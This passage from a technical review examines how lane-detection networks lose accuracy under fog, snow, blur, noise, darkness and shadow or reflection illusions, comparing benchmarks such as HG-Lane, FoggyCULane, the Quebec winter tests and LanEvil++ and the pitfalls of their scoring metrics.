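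The formula needs the distance to every pixel, which a photograph does not contain. Cityscapes has pairs of images from two cameras, and software can estimate distance from the differences between them, but the estimates have errors and large holes. Sakaridis and colleagues repaired them by dividing each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitting a flat surface to each patch that had enough reliable distances. They gave each of the other patches the surface of a similar patch nearby. According to *SynFog*, the finished images still contain holes and abrupt jumps in the fog. Nie and colleagues found errors especially in the foreground, where the nearest lane markings are.

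CULane has only one camera image per scene, so Nie and colleagues used a neural network to estimate distance from it. The network outputs relative distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so their β values of 2, 3 and 4 are not per metre and do not correspond to a known visibility. They chose these values by trial, because much lower ones made the fog almost invisible and much higher ones made it too thick. Zhang, Ma and colleagues later made another foggy version of CULane with a different distance network and β values of 2, 4 and 8. They also named it FoggyCULane, so two scores "on FoggyCULane" may come from different images.

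Some filters ignore distance. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates fog by blending a cloudy pattern into the photograph at an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.8, every marking keeps about 20% of its contrast, whether it is five metres away or fifty. Real fog leaves the nearest markings fairly clear, and a detector can extend its lines from them. An overlay can therefore be harder than real fog near the car and easier far ahead. This may partly explain why Agnihotri and colleagues found that results on synthetic fog predicted results on real fog poorly.

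### What snow, blur and noise remove

Most snow filters imitate falling snow. The one in *RESBev* (2026) draws flakes at random positions and lowers the contrast of the whole image. The flakes break up the lane lines, and because they are about as bright as the paint, a detector can also mistake a row of them for part of a line. But the filter doesn't simulate snow lying on the markings, which is often the main problem on a winter road. SnowyLane's simulator varies how much snow covers them. At the lowest level the markings are visible on a wet road, at the middle level snow partly covers those at the road's edge, and at the highest level it hides all of them. A score for "snow" could refer to falling snow or to covered markings, and a detector may handle one and fail on the other.

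Motion blur averages neighbouring pixels in one direction. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* uses a horizontal version, in which each new pixel is the mean of k pixels in the same row, with k between 15 and 34. If k is 30, a vertical lane line 10 pixels wide keeps a third of its contrast and spreads over about 40 pixels. A horizontal line, such as a stop line, hardly changes. Thin lines lose the most contrast, so the far end of a lane line disappears first.

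The direction of the blur matters for lane detection. When a car drives straight ahead, the image expands outwards from the point where the lane lines meet, so the blur runs along the lines. This closes the gaps between dashes but leaves the sides of the lines fairly sharp. Horizontal blur is closer to what a camera records while the car turns quickly, and it is probably a harder test than the blur of ordinary driving. Zoom blur, which spreads outwards from a central point, imitates forward driving better, but Lambertenghi and colleagues had to leave it out of their live tests because it took 96 milliseconds per frame.

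Defocus blur imitates a badly focused lens by replacing each pixel with the mean of a disk around it. The software library YAMLE, which includes a version of a widely used set of corruption filters, uses a disk radius of 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels, depending on the severity level. A line 4 pixels wide keeps about 78% of its contrast at the lowest level and 25% at the highest. These radii suit photographs 224 pixels wide. The largest disk spans 9% of the width of such a photograph but just over 1% of the width of a CULane image, so the same severity level is a milder test on larger images unless the tester scales the disk with the image.

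A Gaussian noise filter adds a separate random number to every pixel, much as a camera's sensor does in low light. *RESBev* sets the standard deviation of this noise to 10%, 20% or 30% of the image's brightness range. On a scale of 0 to 255, the 30% level is about 77, while fresh paint and asphalt differ by 120. At that level it is hard to tell from a single pixel whether it shows paint, but averaging n pixels reduces the noise by a factor of √n. Averaging 100 pixels of a nearby marking reduces it to about 8, and the paint stands out clearly. A distant marking may cover only four pixels, and averaging those leaves noise of about 38, so worn paint, or paint in fog with a contrast of 20, is lost at that distance.

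Glare can completely erase lane markings from part of an image. The glare filter in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* adds a bright spot and caps pixel values at 255. Near the centre of the spot, paint and asphalt both reach 255, so no processing of that frame can tell them apart there.

### HG-Lane's two stages

Zhao and colleagues started from 5,000 CULane photographs taken in normal conditions and made five new versions of each kind of scene: snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. They used a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. A text prompt describes the weather, and an added network called a ControlNet makes the result follow a second image, the control map.

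The control map has to keep the lane lines in place. An edge map, which marks sharp changes in brightness in the photograph, can fail to do this because edge detection misses faint or worn markings. The model may then leave out a line or paint it somewhere else, which would make the old label wrong for the new image.

To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues drew the labelled lane lines as strips and added them to the edge map. A label runs continuously through the gaps of a dashed line, so using whole strips would have turned dashed lines into solid ones. They kept only the parts of each strip where the photograph has the colour of lane paint:

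Control map = (label strips AND paint-coloured pixels) OR edges

In the first stage, the model adds noise to the photograph and then removes it, guided by the prompt and the control map. This produces the finished images of snow, rain and fog. Images of night and dusk go through a second stage, which uses a ControlNet for image editing to adjust colour and lighting. Zhao and colleagues skip this stage for snow, rain and fog because it controls individual pixels closely, and they wanted some randomness in the flakes, streaks and mist.

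CLRNet's F1 fell from 88.5 with the normal stage order to 62.6 with the colour stage first, which let colours spill over the outlines. Adding the labels to the edge map made less difference, since F1 was already 86.8 with edges alone. These scores are indirect evidence that the labels match the images. A more direct check would be to have people mark the lines on a sample of generated images and measure how far their marks are from the original labels.

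HG-Lane's control map preserves the lane paint, so the snow it adds rarely hides a marking that was visible before. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the labels may introduce a bias in where lines appear. They also suggest generating several versions with different random seeds and choosing among them partly by F1. That is reasonable for training images, but in a test set it would favour images the detector already handles well.

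### Severity levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the severity scale that most later tests follow. Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression). The settings for each level are fixed, so two laboratories that test at level 3 use the same strength of blur. Michaelis and colleagues used the same corruptions and levels and adapted the filters to images of any size.

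Level 3 fog and level 3 brightness are not equally difficult, and the steps between levels of the same corruption can be very uneven. For example, the three levels of darkness in *RESBev* multiply brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3. The second and third are nearly the same test, but they make up two thirds of an average over the levels.

Lambertenghi and colleagues set the intensity levels in PerturbationDrive by eye. They first searched the literature, starting from 2,943 papers and stopping when ten studies in a row added nothing new, and found 38 kinds of image change. They removed shearing, rotation and reflection, which can make the correct steering unclear even to a person. They also removed two methods based on generative models, which they considered too unrealistic or too dependent on familiar images. Without zoom blur, 32 remained. They then strengthened each one until they could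 no longer understand the scene, took the last setting before that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps.

This procedure makes a failure at the highest level harder to excuse, because a person could still make sense of the image. Fixed settings do not guarantee this, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that theirs range from negligible to "pulverizing". But the procedure's limit depends on the viewer and the images. Understanding a scene is also easier than placing a lane line to within 10 pixels, so someone may recognize a foggy country road without knowing where its edge line runs.

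Neither scale corresponds to a physical measurement of the weather. An engineer deciding when a system should switch off would find visibility in metres more useful than a level from 1 to 5, because a roadside sensor can measure it. Only fog filters that use real distances can give visibility in metres.

### Labels for lines that nobody can see

At SnowyLane's highest snow level, no marking or asphalt is visible, yet every frame has exact lane labels. Whether these labels are fair depends on what else the image shows. Half of the frames have posts along the road. On German rural roads of this type, the posts are half a metre outside the edge line and each lane is 3.5 metres wide. Two posts on opposite sides of a two-lane road are therefore 8 metres apart, and the positions of all three lines follow from them. A detector can reasonably be expected to learn this. The other half of the frames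 have no posts, so the detector has to guess from trees and banks of snow. Outputting no lines for these frames may be sensible, but F1 counts every missing line as an error.

In fog, labels taken from the clear photograph can be unfair for the far end of a lane line, because they continue to the horizon even where the marking is no longer visible. With a visibility of 50 metres and the brightness values used earlier, the difference between paint and asphalt falls below one step on the 256-step scale at about 80 metres. Beyond that, rounding removes most of what is left of the marking. A detector can still extend a straight line correctly, but it cannot detect a bend that starts after 90 metres.

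CULane's labels already require some inference, and the car needs to know where its lane is even when the paint isn't visible. So it can be fair to expect a complete driving system to handle an invisible line, even if it's unfair to expect its lane detector to find it. Testers can score frames without visible markings separately, and in those frames count missed lines separately from wrong ones, which are more dangerous.

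Human annotators can help set the scoring tolerance. If several of them mark lines on the corrupted images without seeing the clean versions, the distance between their lines shows how much accuracy the image allows. If the lines differ by 20 pixels, a 10-pixel tolerance is too strict. This takes more work than reusing old labels, but a tester would need it only for a sample of images at the highest corruption levels.

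### Three ways to score the loss

With 15 corruptions and five levels, each detector has 75 results as well as its clean score. Michaelis and colleagues summarize them as mean performance under corruption, or mPC. They average the performance P over the five levels of each corruption and then over the corruptions:

mPC = (1/15) × Σ_c [(1/5) × Σ_s P_c,s]

For a lane detector, the performance measure P would be F1. Dividing the mean performance under corruption (mPC) by the score on clean images (P_clean) gives the relative performance under corruption, rPC = mPC / P_clean, which is the share of its clean performance that the detector keeps on corrupted images.

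Hendrycks and Dietterich start from errors. Their corruption error for a corruption c is the network's error summed over the five levels, divided by the same sum for a baseline network:

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c / Σ_s E_s,c(baseline)

Dividing by a baseline network's error keeps corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating the average. Their baseline is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, but they note that any other would do. They also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, so it compares only the error that corruption adds.

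These scores can rank detectors differently. In the following invented example, the error is 100 minus F1, and each detector's F1 stays the same from one corruption to another.

| | Baseline | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean F1 | 75 | 90 | 70 |
| mPC | 45 | 63 | 56 |
| rPC | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Corruption error | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 90% | 47% |

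Detector B loses 14 points and detector A loses 27. B does better on both measures of loss, but A finds lane lines better in both clean and corrupted images, so A is the better choice for a car that has to drive in fog. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC for this purpose and ask for the other two scores as additional information. A small loss is still useful because the clean score is then a better guide to performance in bad conditions.

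The same discrepancy occurs with real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean ImageNet images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the average corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the average relative corruption error rose slightly, to 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that classifiers had become better at corrupted images mostly because they had become better at all images.

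These averages all weight every corruption equally, so snow and fog, two of the 15, determine only 13% of mPC, the same share as pixelation and JPEG compression. Averaging over levels can also hide a sudden collapse. A detector with F1 scores of 88, 86, 84, 80 and 10 at the five levels has the same mean as one with scores of 70, 70, 70, 69 and 69. The first detector would be preferable in light and moderate fog if the car could recognize dense fog and hand over to the driver. Tables of results for each corruption and level are therefore more useful than mPC alone.

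None of these scores measures whether the output is steady from frame to frame. For image classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or changes size, and counted how often the network's answer changed between neighbouring frames. When the image size changed slightly, ResNet-18 changed its answer 15.6% of the time. For lane detection, one could similarly measure how far each predicted line jumps between frames of a corrupted video. A steering controller has to react to such jumps even if every line is within the tolerance for F1.

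### Separate corruptions for training and testing

Hendrycks and Dietterich, and later Michaelis and colleagues, ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, which stand in for all the conditions that engineers fail to foresee. If a network trains on them, its score measures only how well it handles corruptions it has already seen. Experiments that Hendrycks and Dietterich review suggest that this ability transfers poorly to new ones. For example, networks trained on one type of blur did not become reliable on other types.

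Engineers still need corrupted images to compare settings during development. Both benchmarks provide four more corruptions for this: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. These are fairly similar to some test corruptions. Gaussian blur and defocus blur, for example, both average neighbouring pixels. Using them to choose settings may therefore still favour networks that do well on the test.

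The rule is less suitable for a known condition. A manufacturer that expects its cars to drive in fog has good reason to train on foggy images, and the test must then use fog from another source to check whether the training works. HG-Lane's main training and test images come from the same generator. A detector could improve on them partly by learning how this generator renders snow, which would not help on a real road. Zhao and colleagues therefore also collected and labelled 200 real images for each of their five conditions. Nie and colleagues tested on 182 images of real thick fog and 300 hazy images from another dataset.

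The original photographs also need separating, so that all versions of a photograph, and ideally all frames from one drive, are in the same set. Otherwise, the detector could train on the snowy version of a photograph and be tested on the foggy one. It would already have seen that road with the same lane lines, and could score well by recognizing the place.

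## How much lane detectors lose in bad weather, blur and noise

Snow lowers CLRNet's F1 score the most of the five conditions that Zhao and colleagues generated. They trained the detector only on normal CULane images, once with 4,000 and once with 24,000, keeping one eighth of them for validation each time. They then tested it on 1,000 images of each kind. The table gives F1 at the 0.5 threshold and the drop from the score on normal test images, calculated before rounding.

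| Test images | F1, 4,000 images | Loss | F1, 24,000 images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.0 | – | 87.3 | – |
| Dusk | 80.0 | 3.1 | 75.6 | 11.7 |
| Rain | 70.3 | 12.7 | 71.5 | 15.8 |
| Night | 70.1 | 12.9 | 62.7 | 24.6 |
| Fog | 58.5 | 24.5 | 58.3 | 29.0 |
| Snow | 46.1 | 36.9 | 51.8 | 35.5 |
| All six | 68.7 | | 68.9 | |

The detector trained on 4,000 images kept 56% of its normal-condition F1 in snow, 71% in fog and roughly 85% in rain and at night. Training on six times as many normal images barely changed the overall score but widened the average gap between normal and difficult conditions from 18.0 to 23.3 points.

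With the extra images, CLRNet found about as many lines as before but placed more of them accurately. Its overall F1 at an overlap threshold of 0.75 rose from 46.4 to 50.9.

Zhao and colleagues do not explain why the extra images lowered the night score. Longer training on daylight scenes may have tuned the network to daylight contrast and colours. The fall could also be partly chance, since they give only one result for each training set. When D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers with different random seeds, the scores varied by several points on some corruptions. A fall of 7.4 points would be large for a difference in seed, but only repeated training could rule out chance.

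The snow figure probably understates the problem on a winter road, because HG-Lane's snow rarely covers the markings.

### The same conditions in real photographs

Zhao and colleagues also tested CLRNet on 200 real photographs of each condition. For this test they trained it on original CULane images, and they do not say whether these included any of CULane's night scenes.

| Condition | F1 on generated images | F1 on real photographs |
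|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.3 | 74.8 |
| Fog | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Snow | 46.1 | 35.4 |
| Night | 70.1 | 22.5 |
| Dusk | 80.0 | 20.8 |

With two hundred photographs, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about seven percentage points either side, or more if several photographs come from the same drive. The differences for rain and fog could therefore be mostly chance, but the differences of 48 points for night and 59 for dusk are far too large to be explained that way.

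Part of the gap comes from how the dark images were made. A generated night scene keeps the edges and lane paint of a daylight photograph, so the markings stay sharp across the whole image. In a real night photograph, headlights reach only the nearest markings, oncoming cars cause glare, and the camera needs a longer exposure, which adds blur, or more amplification, which adds noise. A network that finds lines by their edges can therefore do well on the generated scene but badly on the real one.

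But the real photographs also differ from the generated ones in ways unrelated to darkness. They show different roads, and a camera with another lens or mounting position puts lane lines in different parts of the image. Different people drew the labels, possibly with different habits about how far to extend a line. Zhao and colleagues have no real photographs of normal conditions from the same sources, so they have no baseline score for measuring the loss. If CLRNet scored only 60 on clear daytime photographs from those cameras, for example, much of the loss would have causes other than darkness.

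Two results suggest that a change of camera isn't the main cause of the low scores in the dark. First, the rain photographs were also new to the detector trained on original CULane images, yet it did slightly better on them than on generated rain. Second, the same type of network scored 60.0 on the real night photographs and 69.3 on the dusk ones after training that included generated darkness, so most of the lines must be visible enough to find.

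The dusk result is still odd, because dusk is normally easier than night. Low sun shining into the lens or an unusual selection of roads could explain it. The 200 photographs are not enough to conclude that dusk is the hardest condition for lane detectors.

CLRNet also places lines less accurately on the real photographs. Its F1 over all five real conditions was 21.6 at the 0.75 threshold, about 41% of its F1 at the 0.5 threshold. On the six generated categories, this proportion was 67%. Training on generated bad weather raised the F1 on real photographs at both thresholds, but the proportion stayed close to the same, at 40%. The inaccuracy therefore probably comes less from the weather than from differences in cameras, roads or labels.

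### Winter roads in Quebec

Lane datasets rarely show snow lying on the road. According to Gamerdinger and colleagues, public datasets such as BDD100K, a large US driving collection, include rain and a few images of falling snow but no snow-covered roads. They know of two datasets with snow-covered roads, but neither is public or has lane labels.

For *Analyzing Performance Effects of Neural Networks Applied to Lane Recognition* (2022), Ortegon-Sarmiento, Kelouwani and colleagues at the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières filmed their own footage with an action camera mounted on the hood of an electric car. They tested six well-known image classifiers rather than purpose-built lane detectors. They replaced the last layers so that each network outputs the horizontal and vertical positions of seven points on each of the two lines beside the car (28 numbers in total). They trained the networks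 on 2,450 TuSimple images, tested them on 100 images of each condition, and scored them using TuSimple's point accuracy.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, normal | 88.7% | 92.1% | 84.6% |
| Day, light snow | 64.8% | 68.3% | 60.1% |
| Day, moderate snow | 62.6% | 67.0% | 56.7% |
| Night, no snow | 48.6% | 52.0% | 40.4% |
| Partly hidden or shaded road | 32.8% | 39.5% | 23.4% |
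| Night, snow | 14.0% | 15.9% | 12.0% |

The paper's summary states that average accuracy "decreased by 75.2%", a fall in percentage points that applies only to snowy roads at night. The individual accuracies, 88.7% and 14.0%, give a slightly smaller fall of 74.7 points, or 84% of the original accuracy. In daytime snow, accuracy fell by 24 to 26 points, so quoting 75% as the effect of snow in general overstates the daytime loss about threefold.

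Snow and darkness together lowered the networks' scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. Darkness alone lowered scores by 40 points and moderate snow alone by 26. Subtracting both from 88.7% leaves about 22%, but the networks reached only 14%. The comparison is rough because the amount of snow may have differed between the day and night images, but it is still a reason to test combinations of conditions.

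The researchers also found that in snow, the networks often followed false lines formed by the edges of snow and ice. Many predictions had the right shape for the lane but lay to one side of it. A steering controller could not easily detect such an error, because the output looks like an ordinary lane.

The networks' ranking in normal conditions poorly predicted their ranking in other conditions. NASNet was the most accurate in normal conditions but the least accurate at night without snow and on partly hidden roads. ResNet-50 came second in normal conditions and last in both kinds of daytime snow. ResNet-18 came fourth in normal conditions but was the most accurate in every snow test. Six networks are too few to establish a general rule, and their accuracies in normal conditions were within eight points of each other.

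These losses have the same weakness as the results on real photographs in HG-Lane. The normal images came from TuSimple and the difficult ones from the Quebec car, so each loss also reflects a change of camera, roads and labels. Comparing the Quebec images with each other avoids most of this problem. With the same camera on snowy roads, accuracy was about 50 points lower at night than during the day.

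The networks' design probably added to the losses. Most of them received images shrunk from 1,920 pixels wide to 224 or 227, which reduces a 12-pixel-wide marking to less than one and a half pixels. Even a mild loss of contrast can then erase it. Each network also had to output two complete lines for every image, whereas a normal lane detector can discard low-confidence candidates and output nothing.

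### Fog of increasing density

Nie and colleagues measured the effect of fog most cleanly, because they added three densities of fog to the same 9,610 normal CULane test images. They tested five detectors trained on CULane without added fog, including SCNN, the segmentation network that Pan and colleagues released with CULane. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Detector | No fog | Light | Medium | Heavy |
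|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 89.2 | 74.7 | 51.4 | 11.1 |
| ENet-SAD | 88.5 | 71.9 | 50.6 | 12.1 |
| LaneNet | 88.1 | 65.2 | 41.5 | 9.8 |
| ERFNet | 87.5 | 69.6 | 49.7 | 10.2 |
| LaneATT | 85.1 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 10.9 |

Each step up in fog density lowers the score more than the previous one. SCNN loses 15 points in light fog, another 23 in medium fog and another 40 in heavy fog. A single score for "fog" therefore depends mostly on how thick the tester made it. HG-Lane has only one kind of generated fog, and a small change in its density could make CLRNet's score of 58.5 there much higher or lower.

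Fog density affects the scores far more than the choice of detector does. In heavy fog, all five detectors score between 9.8 and 12.1, and LaneATT, an anchor-based network, does no better than SCNN. The differences are larger in medium fog, where LaneNet scores ten points lower than SCNN, although their scores on clear images are only about one point apart.

The same pattern appears with other training data. Nie and colleagues trained SCNN on VIL-100, a set of 10,000 frames from real traffic, and added fog to some of its normal images. F1 fell from 84.3 to 72.8, 54.0 and 13.6 at the three fog densities. These foggy scores are within about three points of the CULane-trained network's scores on foggy CULane images.

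VIL-100 also contains three scenes of real fog or haze, with 100 labelled frames each. The SCNN trained on CULane scored 59.1, 57.0 and 40.2 on them, compared with 78.9 on VIL-100's normal frames. Its scores were therefore 20 to 39 points lower in fog, even though Nie and colleagues describe most of the fog as thin. But the scenes differ in more than fog. The network scored lowest in the third scene, where the fog is relatively thick, but slightly higher in the first scene than in the second, even though the second has thinner fog. Because neighbouring frames look alike, the 300 frames are closer to three independent trials than to 300.

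To test SCNN in thicker real fog, the team collected 182 images from the internet. These had no lane labels, so the team could only count the images in which SCNN found any line at all. It found one in 33 images, or 18%. This count doesn't measure whether the lines were correct, and some of the images were taken by pedestrians or roadside cameras, which makes them a hard test even without fog. In most of the images SCNN output no line, which a driver-assistance system can detect and respond to more easily than a plausible line in the wrong place.

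FoggyLane, the hand-labelled set of real foggy images, doesn't show how much detectors lose in fog, because Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained every detector in their comparison on foggy images before testing it on foggy images. CLRNet's F1 of 92.1 on FoggyLane is therefore the score of a detector prepared for fog. The researchers state that existing detectors get much worse in fog, but their tables include no results for a detector trained only in clear weather.

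In these fog results, scores fall sharply as the overlap threshold rises. CLRNet scores 92.1 at a threshold of 0.5, 72.2 at 0.75 and 41.6 at 0.85. SCNN falls from 84.0 to 56.3 and then to 12.8 at the same thresholds. A tester who reports only the 0.5 threshold would miss this imprecision, but without matching scores for clear images of the same roads, it's impossible to tell how much of it fog causes.

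F1 also combines the near and far parts of a line into a single decision, although fog affects them very differently. Tests on OpenLane avoid this by measuring position error in three-dimensional space and reporting it separately for near and far points, as *Rethinking Lanes and Points in Complex Scenarios for Monocular 3D Lane Detection* (2025) describes. In fog, the far error would probably grow first, which a slow car can tolerate better than a fast one.

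### Blur, noise and compression

There is little evidence on how blur and noise affect lane detectors. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who built the LanEvil++ benchmark of environmental illusions, say that few studies test lane detection under natural corruptions. Earlier work concentrated on image classification and object detection. Driving researchers have mostly used corrupted images to test three-dimensional object detection and segmentation, with filters not designed for lane lines.

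In LanEvil++, Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran a small test of whether their training method for protecting detectors against illusions also helped with other corruptions. They applied weather effects, blur, noise, JPEG compression, sensor faults and changes in brightness and contrast to images, then tested LaneATT after training it in different ways. With their method, its point accuracy stayed between 74% and 88%. On several corruptions, including snow and Gaussian blur, accuracy was one or two points higher than with other methods.

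That range is hard to convert into a performance loss because the researchers compare training methods and don't report exact figures for each corruption or the severity levels they used. A reader can't tell whether the 74% came from strong noise or mild compression, or how far an ordinary LaneATT's score would fall.

Point accuracy is also a lenient measure of the effect of blur. Gaussian blur spreads a marking equally to both sides, so its centre doesn't move. The detector may become less certain of the position, but a point still counts as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the true position in an image 1,280 pixels wide. In the main LanEvil++ tests, which use illusions, F1 fell by about twice as many points as accuracy. If blur has a similar effect, the accuracy range makes LaneATT look more robust than it is.

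*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann, 2020) notes that earlier experiments found noise especially harmful to image networks, and then tests networks that label every pixel. Segmentation lane detectors work in a similar way, so strong noise is likely to hurt them too. The size of the loss could be quite different, though, because a detector can combine weak evidence along the whole length of a lane line, which a network labeling a small, distant object can't do.

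Researchers have also tested networks that use a car's cameras to map lane dividers and road edges as seen from above. The tests cover snow, fog, motion blur, low light, excessive brightness, reduced colour depth, missing frames and a failed camera. This mapping task is closer to lane detection because the networks have to locate some of the same lines. But they usually combine several cameras, and their scores depend on positions on the ground instead of in the image. A result for motion blur in these tests may be a reason to test lane detectors on blur, but it can't be used to work out how many F1 points CLRNet would lose.

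A proper measurement is technically feasible, because blur and noise filters leave lane labels valid and the code for most of the detectors is public. Claims that lane detectors tolerate blur better than fog, or noise better than snow, are guesses until someone publishes F1 scores for each detector, corruption and severity level.

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

The losses of 75% for snow at night in Quebec, 37 points for generated snow and 78 points for heavy fog are different quantities, so they can't be compared directly. For example, CLRNet's fall in F1 from 83.0 to 46.1 can be reported as a loss of 36.9 points, a loss of 44%, or a 217% increase in errors, if errors are counted as 100 minus F1 (from 17.0 to 53.9).

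The scores also measure different things. The adapted classifiers in Quebec lost about 26 points in moderate daytime snow and CLRNet lost 37 in generated snow, but these figures don't show that AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, handles snow better than a modern lane detector. Ortegon-Sarmiento and colleagues counted individual points on two lines, so a partly correct line earned partial credit, while Zhao and colleagues counted whole lines. The snow and the number of visible markings also differed.

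Scores may not be comparable even when the datasets share a name. SCNN scores 72.9 on Zhang, Ma and colleagues' FoggyCULane and 11.1 on the heavy-fog images in Nie and colleagues' FoggyCULane. The fog differs between the two datasets, and only the higher-scoring SCNN was trained on foggy images. The higher score also covers all of CULane's categories, while the lower one covers only scenes that were normal before the fog was added.

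Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies. It is reasonable to say that heavy fog hurts SCNN far more than light fog, or that the Quebec networks did worse in snow at night than in snow by day. In all the studies, detectors trained on ordinary images lose a lot in some conditions, often more than 20 points. The worst condition varies between studies. Snow is the hardest of the generated HG-Lane conditions, while night and dusk are harder than snow in the real photographs. In Quebec, darkness without snow was harder than snow by day.

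### A weather mix

Suppose a car drives 85% of the time in normal conditions, 8% in rain, 3% in fog and 4% in snow. Using the scores of the CLRNet trained on 4,000 normal images, the weighted average is:

0.85 × 83.0 + 0.08 × 70.3 + 0.03 × 58.5 + 0.04 × 46.1 = 79.8

This is only 3.2 points below the clean score. Snow accounts for 1.5 points, rain for 1.0 and fog for 0.7. Rain lowers the average more than fog because it is more common in this mix, although CLRNet loses only about half as much F1 in rain as in fog. The CLRNet trained on 24,000 images averages 83.7, so the extra normal images do help for this mix.

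This average is approximate, because F1 also weights each condition by its number of labelled and predicted lines. Suppose every image has four labelled lines, and the detector predicts four lines per image in all conditions except snow, where it predicts two. Each snowy image then contributes six lines instead of eight, and the overall F1 becomes 80.1.

The difference is small in this example but can be large. On Zhao and colleagues' real photographs, the plain mean of the five scores is 40.7, but the reported overall F1 is 53.0. Unequal numbers of predicted lines can't explain the whole gap, because the overall F1 could not exceed about 49 if each condition had the same number of labelled lines. Either the rain photographs, which have by far the highest score, contain more labelled lines than the others, or the overall figure includes further images.

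Replacing the rain, fog and snow scores from generated images with those from real photographs hardly changes the weighted average, which falls from 79.8 to 79.5. But if a quarter of driving is at night and the rest follows the same weather mix, the average is 77.4 with the scores from generated images and 65.2 with those from real photographs. Almost all of that 12-point gap comes from the night score, which is based on 200 photographs.

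## Shadows, reflections and road marks mistaken for lanes

On Quebec's winter roads, networks often followed the edges of snow and ice as if they were lane lines. On a clear day, a detector can also mistake the shadow of a fence, a tire mark or a strip of road repair for a lane line. Such natural patterns on or near the road are called environmental illusions.

Fog, blur and noise make the real lane markings harder to see, usually across the whole image. A shadow, reflection or unrelated road mark can look like a lane marking in one place while the rest of the image stays sharp, so a check for low contrast or poor focus would not detect the problem.

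Brightness alone may not distinguish a false lane line from paint. Suppose, as in the fog example, that sunlit asphalt has a brightness of 80 and sunlit paint 200. If a railing's shadow cuts the light to 40%, paint in the shadow has a brightness of 80, the same as a strip of bare asphalt sunlit through a gap between the rails. The detector then has to tell the two apart by shape and position.

F1 is more useful than point accuracy for detecting false lines, because point accuracy counts only labelled points. If a detector finds all four labelled lines and adds a fifth along a shadow, its point accuracy stays at 100%, but its precision falls to 80% and its F1 to 0.89.

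### The scenes in LanEvil++

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built LanEvil++ (published in July 2026) in the CARLA simulator. It covers 14 types of illusion in 94 scenes. The team chose the types using US and UK crash records, how often each pattern appears in driving datasets, and failures logged by OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance system.

| Group | Types | Images with illusion | Images without |
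|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tire marks, guard rails | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 6,441 | 2,051 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 17,000 | 4,600 |

The benchmark uses "illusion" loosely. Pedestrians and vehicles mostly hide lane lines rather than resemble them, and reflected sunlight washes the lines out. A streetlight reflected on a wet road can both obscure a lane line and look like one, because its white or yellow streak has the colour of lane paint.

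Every illusion scene has an original version with the same road and camera but no illusion. CULane's shadow category has no such pairs. The illusions come in five severity levels, which change properties such as the number of pedestrians or the strength of the light. The detectors train on 40,000 simulated images without the designed illusions, which appear only at test time.

The test set has 50,292 images but far fewer independent trials, because each case consists of 50 to 300 consecutive frames, according to LanEvil's *Detailed explanation of the dataset*. That makes at most about 1,000 sequences and possibly fewer than 200.

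### GANet, SCNN and five other detectors

*LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the benchmark, tested five detectors, which lost an average of 5.37 points of accuracy and 10.70 points of F1. LanEvil++ adds LaneFormer and CLRNet, which brings the average losses to 5.27 and 10.49 points. The table gives the published averages for each detector.

| Detector | Accuracy, original | Loss | F1, original | F1, with illusions | Loss |
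|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneFormer | 90.0 | 5.3 | 86.1 | 75.7 | 10.4 |
| CLRNet | 88.2 | 4.7 | 83.4 | 73.9 | 9.5 |
| GANet | 88.1 | 7.5 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 14.6 |
| LaneATT | 78.9 | 5.3 | 53.8 | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| SCNN | 69.4 | 4.1 | 49.2 | 37.7 | 11.5 |
| BezierLaneNet | 75.5 | 5.5 | 48.0 | 39.5 | 8.5 |
| UFLD | 69.9 | 4.4 | 31.7 | 23.6 | 8.1 |

Of the seven detectors, GANet, a keypoint network, loses the most on both scores when illusions are present. SCNN loses the least accuracy but is one of the worst of the seven, so a small accuracy loss is not a good reason to choose a detector. GANet is far better than SCNN in every condition, and its F1 with illusions, 68.6, is 19 points above SCNN's F1 without them.

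SCNN's small accuracy loss isn't good evidence of robustness either, because its F1 score falls by 11.5 points, the second-largest drop. That is 23% of its original F1, compared with 18% for GANet. UFLD loses the fewest F1 points but the largest share of its original F1, about a quarter. LaneFormer and CLRNet each lose about 12%.

Clean F1 predicts the detectors' ranking under illusions well in this test. The order is the same with and without illusions, except that SCNN and BezierLaneNet swap places. The seven detectors' clean scores range from 32 to 86, and Miller and colleagues found their straight-line trends in comparisons across a similarly wide range.

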